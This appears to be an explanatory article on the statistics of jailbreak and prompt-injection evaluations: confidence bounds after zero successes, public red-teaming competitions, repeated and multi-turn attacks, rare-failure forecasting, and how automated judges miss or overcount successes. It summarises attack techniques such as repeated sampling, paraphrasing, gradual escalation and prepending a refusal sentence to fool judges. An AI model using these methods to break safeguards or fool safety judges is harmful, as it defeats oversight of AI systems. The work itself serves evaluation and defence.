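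A prior can make the score finite, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses one. As with upper bounds after zero successes, the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a model passes 400 items that all have difficulty 0. If the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of θ is 4.5, which implies a failure rate of 1.1%. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate is 5.6 and the implied failure rate is 0.35%.

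Items can be uninformative for the same reason. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), a study of eight benchmarks and up to 192 models, drops every item on which all the models had the same result, because such items can't be used to distinguish between models. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes around 100,000 responses, most of which do little to rank the models.

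*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes a saturation index by Akhtar and colleagues. The index adjusts the gap between the best and fifth-best scores for the size of the test, then converts it into a number that approaches 1 as the gap closes. Values of 0.9 or more count as very high saturation. If five models tied at zero successful attacks, the index would be exactly 1.

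### What large competitions can tell apart

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack anonymised models for prizes. These competitions produce far more attempts than most benchmarks. The table lists three of the competitions, with the success rate per attempt for the hardest and easiest models to break.

| Competition | Models | Attempts | Hardest to break | Easiest to break |
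|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, March–April 2025 | 22 | 1.8 million | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking), 1.47% | Llama 3.3 70B, 6.49% |
| Indirect prompt injection competition | 13 | 271,588 | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 24 | – | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% |

The figures in the first row come from Gray Swan (2025), those in the second from Dziemian and colleagues, and those in the third from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker also gives a total of 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. That total covers 26 models and isn't attributed to a named competition, so it should not be credited to Hazard Hunt, which had 24. The 5.7 million attempts are individual user messages, whereas the first two competitions counted whole chats. Gray Swan's overall record since September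 2024 covers 19 competitions, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations.

None of the models in these three competitions scored zero. In the 2025 challenge, attackers broke the hardest model 1,613 times in 110,089 chats, a rate of 1.47%. In a test with only 100 independent attempts, a model with that true rate would score zero 23% of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.3% would score zero 74% of the time. A single attacker can also easily fail on every attempt. Of the 4,508 people who made the 5.7 million attempts, only 1,179 ever succeeded.

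Even at this scale, some neighbouring ranks are uncertain. In the 2025 challenge, GPT-4o ranked fourth at 2.41% and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked fifth at 2.44%. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.65). The first- and second-place rates, 1.47% and 1.61%, differ significantly if every chat counts as independent (p = 0.004), but not after a Bonferroni correction for the 231 possible pairs. The chats were also not independent, because participants reused attacks that worked. A design effect of just 2.2 would make the difference insignificant even without the correction.

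Even with more attempts, models may be tested under unequal conditions. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end of the 2025 challenge, so its attackers had already practised for weeks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the challenge, notes that this may have inflated o3's attack success rate. In the prompt injection competition, participants could choose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues still think the ranking mostly reflects differences between the models. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, the number of attackers did not clearly affect the success rate, and the order stayed largely the same throughout the competition.

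The large gaps between models are much more reliable. Attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main competition, but Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. CAISI concludes that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of different models. A model with a low overall attack success rate can also have a rate of zero in many individual scenarios. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and had no success in 24 scenarios.

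### Ways to separate models near zero

Stronger attacks can raise success rates that were at or near zero. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model and ran them against all 13. Success rates, which had ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% in the competition, rose to between 2.5% and 53%. Some of that spread comes from how they chose the attacks. Only 44 came from successes against Claude Opus 4.5, while easily broken models contributed many more, so those models faced more attacks that had already worked on them. The order also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest to break by a wide margin in the competition, but two other models did worse on the collected attacks.

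Testers can also match the difficulty to each model. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) searches for items that a model should pass about half the time. In the Rasch model, the information from an item is proportional to the chance of passing times the chance of failing, so one item with a 50% failure rate is about as informative as 25 items with a 1% failure rate. But different models then get different items, so the comparison depends on accurate estimates of the items' difficulty.

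Adding attempts can help rank the models, but small differences take many attempts to detect. On the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeed 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, a two-sided test needs about 3,500 independent attempts on each model. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defends a set of 200 questions on the grounds that adding more would narrow the margin of error only slightly. That is true of any reasonably large test, and the margin may still be too wide to compare models. With a yes-or-no judge and 200 questions, a model would need a success rate of at least 3% to differ significantly from one at zero.

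A paired design runs the same goals on both models and compares only the goals where their results differ. This removes the noise from giving one model easier goals, and it can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed when attacks succeed on many of the same goals for both models. It helps little when no attack succeeds on one of the models. McNemar's exact test, the usual test for paired results, gives p = 0.063 for five successes against none and 0.031 for six, so a significant difference still requires six successes. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their authority, takes this limit into account when it compares test conditions on 45 paired scenarios. It reports the smallest effect each comparison could reliably detect and allows for cases where so few scenarios changed that no result could have been significant.

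Some questions, such as whether more capable models are more secure, require testing more models rather than making more attempts on each one. Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.31 between capability and attack success across 13 models, but it was not statistically significant. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculates that a panel of 18 models has only about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. The chance is lower with 13 models, so the result leaves the question open.

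A leaderboard can report a tie when the data cannot separate models. Suppose attacks on models A, B, C and D succeed 0, 0, 3 and 7 times in 100 attempts each. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, D differs significantly from A and B (p = 0.014), but C does not differ significantly from any of the others. C is therefore tied with A and B and also with D, but A and B are not tied with D, and a single numbered list cannot show this. A leaderboard can avoid the problem by printing each model's interval and the range of ranks it could hold. Changing the measure does not always break a tie. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the estimated cost of breaking them, but it can give only a minimum of $14,000 for the two models that withstood every attack.

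## Would a more persistent attacker also have failed?

Many safety tests try each goal once, but an attacker who gets a refusal can try again. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model refuses a request 99 times out of 100 (p = 1%), an attacker who keeps trying has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 and 99% within 500.

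### Why the spread across goals matters

Across a list of goals, how much persistence helps an attacker depends on how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies from goal to goal. Suppose 0.5% of single attempts succeed against each of two models. On Model X, every goal has p = 0.5%. On Model Y, 1% of the goals have p = 50% and the rest are impossible.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
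| Goals achieved with 1 attempt each | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Goals achieved within 10 attempts | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Goals achieved within 100 attempts | 39% | 1.0% |
| Chance of no success on 50 random goals, 1 attempt each | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of no success on 50 random goals, 10 attempts each | 8% | 61% |

A test with one attempt per goal is equally likely to show zero successes for both models, so it cannot distinguish them. Ten attempts per goal would usually produce at least one success against Model X. Repeated runs of the same goal do little to tighten the bound on the success rate per attempt, but they are direct evidence about persistent attackers.

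For a given single-attempt success rate, repeated attempts help an attacker most when all goals are equally hard, as on Model X. In this worst case, if an attacker tries each of n goals once and never succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the share of goals that would fall within k attempts of the same kind is 1 − 0.05^(k/n). For 100 attempts per goal, the bound is 9.5% if the test covered 3,000 goals, 63% if it covered 300 and more than 99% if it covered 50. A result of 0 out of 50 is therefore compatible with almost any success rate for an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each goal.

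The formula treats p as fixed, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can raise it. A provider can also limit k by suspending suspicious accounts.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often an attacker could succeed just by repeating a request. They took 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreaks. They sent each one 50 times, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one of the 50 responses as a success. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best jailbreak had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others below 60%.

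The 83% needs qualification. The experiment used a different judge from the original study and a temperature of 2.0, which makes answers far more random than usual. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues had found a 31% success rate when each request was made once in plain form, so this model's rate was well above zero even without repeated attempts. The experiment shows that repeating a request can be about as effective as an elaborate jailbreak when one success is enough, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend repetition as a baseline for new attacks.

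Their second experiment shows the effect of the spread. They sent 100 other requests to the larger Llama 2 13B Chat and collected 49 responses per request at each of many settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, so an attacker with 49 tries could succeed on more of them.

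In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) started with models whose attack success rates were much closer to zero. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models with public weights. The table compares each model's single most likely response with 10,000 responses at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, 1 response each | At least one harmful response in 10,000 |
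|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The attack success rates of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-7B are almost equal after one response but 37 percentage points apart after 10,000. More responses can also change the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 responses each.

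Judge errors could explain part of the increase, because each extra response gives the judge another chance to flag a safe response by mistake. A judge that makes this mistake once in 10,000 safe responses would flag at least one of 10,000 refusals 63% of the time. But the judge in these tests flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are equally common for all the models, they account for at most 18 percentage points of any figure in the last column.

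Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, examined how stable such successes are. When they counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts in a row, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rates did not fall when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop came from random verdicts on borderline responses. Their test set was so small that one changed verdict could move a rate by ten points. Still, a person should read any success that appears once in thousands of attempts before anyone relies on it.

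Rewording a request can help an attacker far more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the target. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective paraphrase. A test that repeats one wording thousands of times can miss another wording that succeeds far more often.

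### Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors

In November 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety report that includes prompt injection results for several numbers of attempts. One set came from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which uses attacks from the company's public competition that had worked on several models. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat presents these figures as coding results, but the card's coding results come from a different test and are much lower.

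If all the benchmark's goals had been equally hard, a success rate of 4.7% per attempt would have grown to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate levelled off much earlier, so some goals must have been far harder than others. All three measured figures fit a simple pattern in which each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest. Other patterns would fit too, including ones in which the remaining goals are merely very hard and attacks on them would start to succeed after thousands of attempts.

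Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its injections as it goes, to test coding and computer use, where the model operates a desktop through screenshots and clicks. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 without additional safeguards. With extended thinking, the model reasons at length before it acts. The last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate.

| Test | Mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts if all goals were equally hard |
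|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | about 45% |
| Coding | Standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | about 75% |
| Computer use | Extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Computer use | Standard | 0.71% | 28.6% | about 76% |

The coding rates are small enough that a test with one attempt on each of 100 goals would often have recorded no successful attacks. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was much more vulnerable. After 200 attempts, Shade's success rate against it in coding was 70.0% with extended thinking and 87.5% without.

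The zero for computer use came from 200 adaptive attempts per goal, so it is much stronger evidence than a zero from single attempts. But there were probably few goals. Every 200-attempt rate for computer use in the card is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that there were 14 goals. If so, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar goals that Shade could achieve in 200 attempts is 19%. Shade would also have achieved four goals in one mode and none in the other, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.10). Anthropic described the benchmark as saturated and said it would develop stronger attacks.

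The next Opus model did not repeat this zero. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a success rate of 0% in coding after 200 attempts. But in computer use with extended thinking, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. These figures show that a zero on one kind of task is weak evidence of robustness on another. They do not establish that Opus 4.6 was less robust than Opus 4.5, because the attacks may have improved between the two models' system cards.

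Later models did better. Attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, had a 0% success rate across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That gives an upper bound of 2.3% for similar scenarios under the same attack. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 0.13% to 2.0%, depending on how the successes were spread across goals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes.

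### Several turns instead of one

An attacker can also persist within a conversation by rephrasing a refused request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or escalating gradually. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared these multi-turn attacks with single prompts on 15 closed models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models, in 1,456 conversations.

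| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

Each model faced only about 97 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each, so the multi-turn rates are less precise than rates from the same number of independent attacks. But the increases in the table are far too large to be due to chance, even if each conversation counts as a single observation.

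How much of the increase comes from persistence is harder to tell. Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in the multi-turn test, and for Nova Lite the success rate fell by 35 percentage points. Extra messages are optional, so allowing them cannot make an attacker worse off. The two tests must therefore have differed in other ways, such as the goals or the style of attack, and those differences could also have inflated the increases for other models. Conley and Chang describe their study as comparative rather than causal. They also tested the models without the filters and standing instructions that a finished product might have.

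Settings also had a large effect. The multi-turn attack success rate against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on.

None of the 15 models had a zero attack success rate on single prompts, so the study does not directly show whether multi-turn attacks would succeed against a model that did. In the experiment by Pratap and colleagues, however, multi-turn attacks worked on all four models that had refused every single-message jailbreak.

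### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer may want to know what will happen over a million requests after testing only a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, developed a method for this. It uses the probability that each request produces a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refused every time during the test. Most of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high the highest one will be in a larger set:

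1. Measure the probability p for each request in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line. For 90,000 requests, find the score that only one request in 90,000 should reach, and convert it back into a probability.

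The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues argue that the one that produces this line fits best.

They tested the method on up to 100,000 machine-written requests for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% over all test sizes. The misses could be large, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

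Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's word probabilities without generating any text. This takes little compute, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated 100 or more answers per request and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one request would work more often than not.

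The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. They also warn that a forecast based on ten values depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the test.

A tester who can only count harmful answers cannot extrapolate if there are none. Every estimated probability is then zero, and zero has no logarithm, so there are no scores to fit a line to. In the Haiku test, Jones and colleagues raised the number of answers per request from 100 to 500 for substances where fewer than ten requests had produced a harmful answer. Another forecasting formula would not solve the problem, because neither the spread of p across goals nor the within-goal correlation can be estimated when every attempt has failed.

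A developer with access to the model's weights can get non-zero estimates without waiting for a failure. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original model is then (100 ÷ 500) ÷ 2,000, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 answers on average to find one harmful answer.

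These estimates mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 answers and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But Angell and colleagues left out the requests for which the direct count was zero, so the comparison does not check the smallest estimates, some below one in a billion. Outside testers of closed models also cannot use the method, because they cannot alter the activations. After a test with no successes, they can report an upper bound on the success rate or make more attempts.

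## Could the judge have missed successful attacks?

An upper bound of 1% after 300 attempts with no recorded successes assumes that the judge recognised every real success. Judges make mistakes in both directions. Judge sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that it counts as successes.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It counts 40 of the 50 successes and adds about 10 of the 950 failures. The measured rate is 5%, which happens to match the true rate even though a fifth of the counted successes are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

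expected measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

### What the formula implies for a zero

Zero successes in 300 attempts put an upper bound of 1.0% on the measured rate, which is the whole right-hand side of the formula. The false-positive part cannot be negative, so sensitivity × true rate is also at most 1.0%. Dividing by the sensitivity gives

upper bound on the true rate = upper bound on the measured rate ÷ sensitivity

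The bound is 1% if the judge's sensitivity is 1, 2% if it is 0.5, and 10% if it is 0.1. So if the judge misses nine successful attacks in ten, 300 attempts give about the same bound as 30 attempts with a perfect judge.

The usual correction for judge errors does not help here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the formula for the true rate:

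estimated true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If the measured rate and the false-positive rate are both zero, the estimate is zero whether the judge catches every successful attack or only one in a hundred. If the measured rate is zero but the judge is known to make some false positives, the estimate is usually negative. Even when some attacks succeed, the estimator can be unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this happens when the judge's sensitivity is barely higher than its false-positive rate, because the estimator then divides by a number close to zero.

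A zero can also be a sign that the scoring went wrong. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes, it has only about a 0.2% chance of marking none in 300 failed attempts (0.98^300). A tester who gets a zero from such a judge should ask why the usual false positives are missing. The reason may be harmless, since judges rarely mistake short, flat refusals for successes and the 2% may come from messier replies. But the judge's verdicts may also have been left out of the final count.

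### How often judges miss successes

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 replies to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each reply, and the majority label was "harmful" for about 270 replies. One judge was a classifier that the makers of HarmBench had trained for this task. The other three were small general-purpose models that Gao instructed to decide whether a reply complied with the request. The last column is calculated from the sensitivity.

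| Judge | Sensitivity | Share of counted successes that were real | Upper bound after 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 17% |

Qwen2.5-3B identified only 16 of about 270 harmful replies. Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the share of counted successes that are real. This corrects for overcounting, but doesn't change a reported rate of zero.

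Gao then added harmless text around the harmful part of replies that each judge had correctly flagged. A single refusal sentence at the start changed between 39% and 88% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. Two annotators checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had changed and, after settling their disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful. In two cases the refusal sentence had misled one of the annotators too. The measured attack success rate could therefore be much too low for a model that apologises and then complies. Gao also changed 21 of 30 of the classifier's verdicts with an attack that used the classifier's weights, but that takes deliberate manipulation, so it is unlikely to explain an ordinary zero.

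These sensitivities are not typical of all judges, because Gao used small models, did not tune their instructions and gave them only the first 512 tokens (word pieces) of each reply. Larger judges may do much better.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight judges on the same replies. The researchers used one published attack to send 520 harmful requests to each of two Llama models. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies and found 48 successful attacks. The table shows four of the judges, and its last two columns are calculated from the judges' error counts.

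| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures counted as successes, of 992 | Upper bound after 0 of 300 | Chance of 0 of 300 if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 1.8% | 16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.7% | practically none |

A zero from Llama Guard 3 would be strong evidence that the attacks failed, because this judge missed few successful attacks and tended to overcount them. But a judge can count failed attacks as successes and still miss many real ones. OpenAI Moderation looks only at the reply, so it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed.

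The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the successes in Gao's test but only 56% in this one. Gao used the same replies that the classifier's developers had used to validate it. At least 14 of the 21 successes it missed here were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier counts only unambiguous examples of the requested behaviour, while the human labeller counted fake news that could plausibly cause harm. Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as harm. A sensitivity measured on one set of replies may not hold for another.

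The success rate also depends on how harmful a response must be to count as a success. One of Wan and colleagues' judges rated harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% if a score of 3 or higher counted as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 did. At those rates, a test with 100 independent attempts would find no successes 1% of the time under the looser rule and 27% of the time under the stricter one.

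Requiring a judge to give the same harmful verdict several times can also lower its sensitivity. When Monteuuis and colleagues required ten harmful verdicts in a row, one attack's success rate was 86% with the judge's temperature at 0 and 32% at 1. A judge that flags a borderline reply half the time will flag it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

### Judges that count too many successes

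Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The replies came from four open models under five attacks. By the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of them (78%) harmless, although its text swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful replies.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. Many judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

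This does not mean that judges are close to guessing in an ordinary test. People labelled only replies that the first judge had flagged, so the study left out plain refusals, which are how most failed attacks end. It also cannot show how many successes the first judge missed. The study is good evidence of overcounting, but overcounting cannot produce a success rate of zero.

Nguyen and colleagues show that judges can give very different success counts for the same attack. The attack translates a harmful request into languages that are rare in training data, then translates the replies back into English. They tried it with 50 requests on each of three models. The number of successes among these 150 cases was 144 according to a search for refusal phrases, 94 according to a trained classifier, and 4 according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were.

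The low count was nearer the truth because many of the replies did not answer the request. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For example, when asked for a letter making false accusations to somebody's employer, the model returned a sentence describing such a letter. These replies contained no refusal phrase, but they gave an attacker nothing useful. The classifier counted 40 successes on Vicuna, at least 21 of which were translations, while the language-model judge counted 3. Nobody labelled all the replies, so the exact number of successes is unknown.

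Which judge is stricter varies by jailbreak. On the jailbreak that uses layers of fiction, the classifier was stricter and counted no successes.

Two other zeros from the same experiments are not equally well supported. The language-model judge counted no successes on Llama 2 for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The search for refusal phrases also counted none, because every reply contained at least one. The judge also counted no successes on Llama 2 for an attack that repeatedly rewords the request, but the search counted 33 of 50 replies as successes because they contained no refusal phrase. Those 33 replies may be as useless as the translations, but a person would have to read them to find out.

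### Errors that differ between models

A judge can make one model look safer than another even if attacks work equally well on both. In Wan and colleagues' test, human labels put the attack success rate at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier missed 5 of 22 successes on Llama-2 and 16 of 26 on Llama-3, and measured success rates of 4.4% and 1.9%. This gap was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. But if those were the judge's long-run rates, a test with 100 independent attempts would record no successes about 1% of the time for Llama-2 and 14% of the time for Llama-3. If the judge recorded no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bounds on the true success rates, corrected for missed attacks, would be 1.3% and 2.6%. OpenAI Moderation instead made Llama-3 look less safe, measuring 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3.

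A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes more misses than false positives on the first system and the reverse on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 for harm.

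Punctuation alone can make a judge misclassify responses. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 jailbreak prompts to each of seven open models. Their rule-based judge searched for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals that used curly ones. At least 80 of the 472 responses it counted as successful attacks were refusals, and 49 of those came from Llama-3.1-8B. The judge gave this model a success rate of 40.8%, compared with 16.8% for the older Llama-3-8B. Removing the 49 refusals lowers the newer model's rate to about 21%. A language-model judge gave 18.4% for the newer model and 17.2% for the older one. These last two figures are provisional, because Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated this judge against human labels, and a non-expert's preliminary check found much lower harm rates.

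### Replies that never got a proper verdict

Some errors come from the software around the judge. Many test programs count every reply not marked as a successful attack as a failed one, including replies the program cannot process.

A judge that counts everything except clear compliance as refusal could miss a successful attack when a harmful answer is cut off. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a large model refused 5 of 100 harmless prompts, and another 21 replies ran past the length limit. Under that rule, the reported refusal rate would have been 26% instead of 5%. The study avoids this by giving unfinished replies their own category.

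A judge can also miss successful attacks because it returns no answer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested reasoning models as judges with a limit of 16 tokens. The models used all 16 on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, with no error message. A simple program would then fill in a default score, and if the default is "safe", it would record every attack as a failure. With 500 tokens, the same models classified almost everything correctly.

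Some studies deliberately count technical failures as refusals. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), the main judge treats connection errors, provider blocks and replies of fewer than 10 characters as failed attacks. It applied this rule to about 215,000 replies. The study also reports results from a language-model judge, which makes problems easier to notice. Without such a check, a model whose provider had an outage during the test would look robust.

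*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* lists twelve defects that its researchers found in their own testing, six of which made models look safer than they were. In one, the judge counted as refusals replies that only repeated the encoded request. In another, the program recorded missing measurements as "false". The paper argues that errors that make models look safer survive because nobody looks for them, and that a broken safety evaluation reports by default that no attack succeeded.

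Automatic grading can miss every failure, as an example from outside safety testing shows. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but these notes could not affect the result because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Testing more conversations would have tightened the upper bound on how often the check flags a conversation, but not on how often the agent makes mistakes.

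A benchmark can also fail to insert the attack. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a prompt injection benchmark and found that its program had never inserted 39 of the 43 attacks but had counted all 43 as attempts. Missing attacks would normally push the success rate towards zero, but a second error hid this effect. The program counted a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task needed the same tool. The benchmark had reported a success rate of 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

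After Shaw fixed both errors, none of the 43 attacks succeeded on that model. The saved logs show that the model read the injected text in 41 cases, so this zero is evidence about how it responds. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 7%. A zero from the original program would have been based on only four genuine attempts, giving an upper bound of 53%. Shaw still does not call the model safe, because the attacks were not adapted to it. The new program will not start if an attack is placed where the agent will never read it.

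### Checking the judge after a zero

The most direct check is for people to read the replies. If they read a random 100 of the 300 and find no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 3.0% and does not depend on the automated judge. Reading all 300 and also finding none brings the bound back to 1.0%. The readers should not know which model wrote a reply or what the judge decided.

Two 2026 papers ran blind checks of this kind. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, the main judge counted 5 failed attacks as successes among 97 replies and missed no real successes, while the strictest of the other judges missed 10. In *SynChain*, the judge counted 4 failed attacks as successes among 100 agent runs and also missed none. Both samples contained plenty of real successes, so the judges had many chances to miss one. A sample taken after a zero result would probably contain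 few. At a true success rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 replies would contain about one success, too few to estimate how often the judge misses them.

A second judge can help people choose which replies to read. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes, so a person could have found most of the successes by reading about a tenth of the replies. When a strict judge finds no successes, a good start is to run a lenient judge and read the replies it flags.

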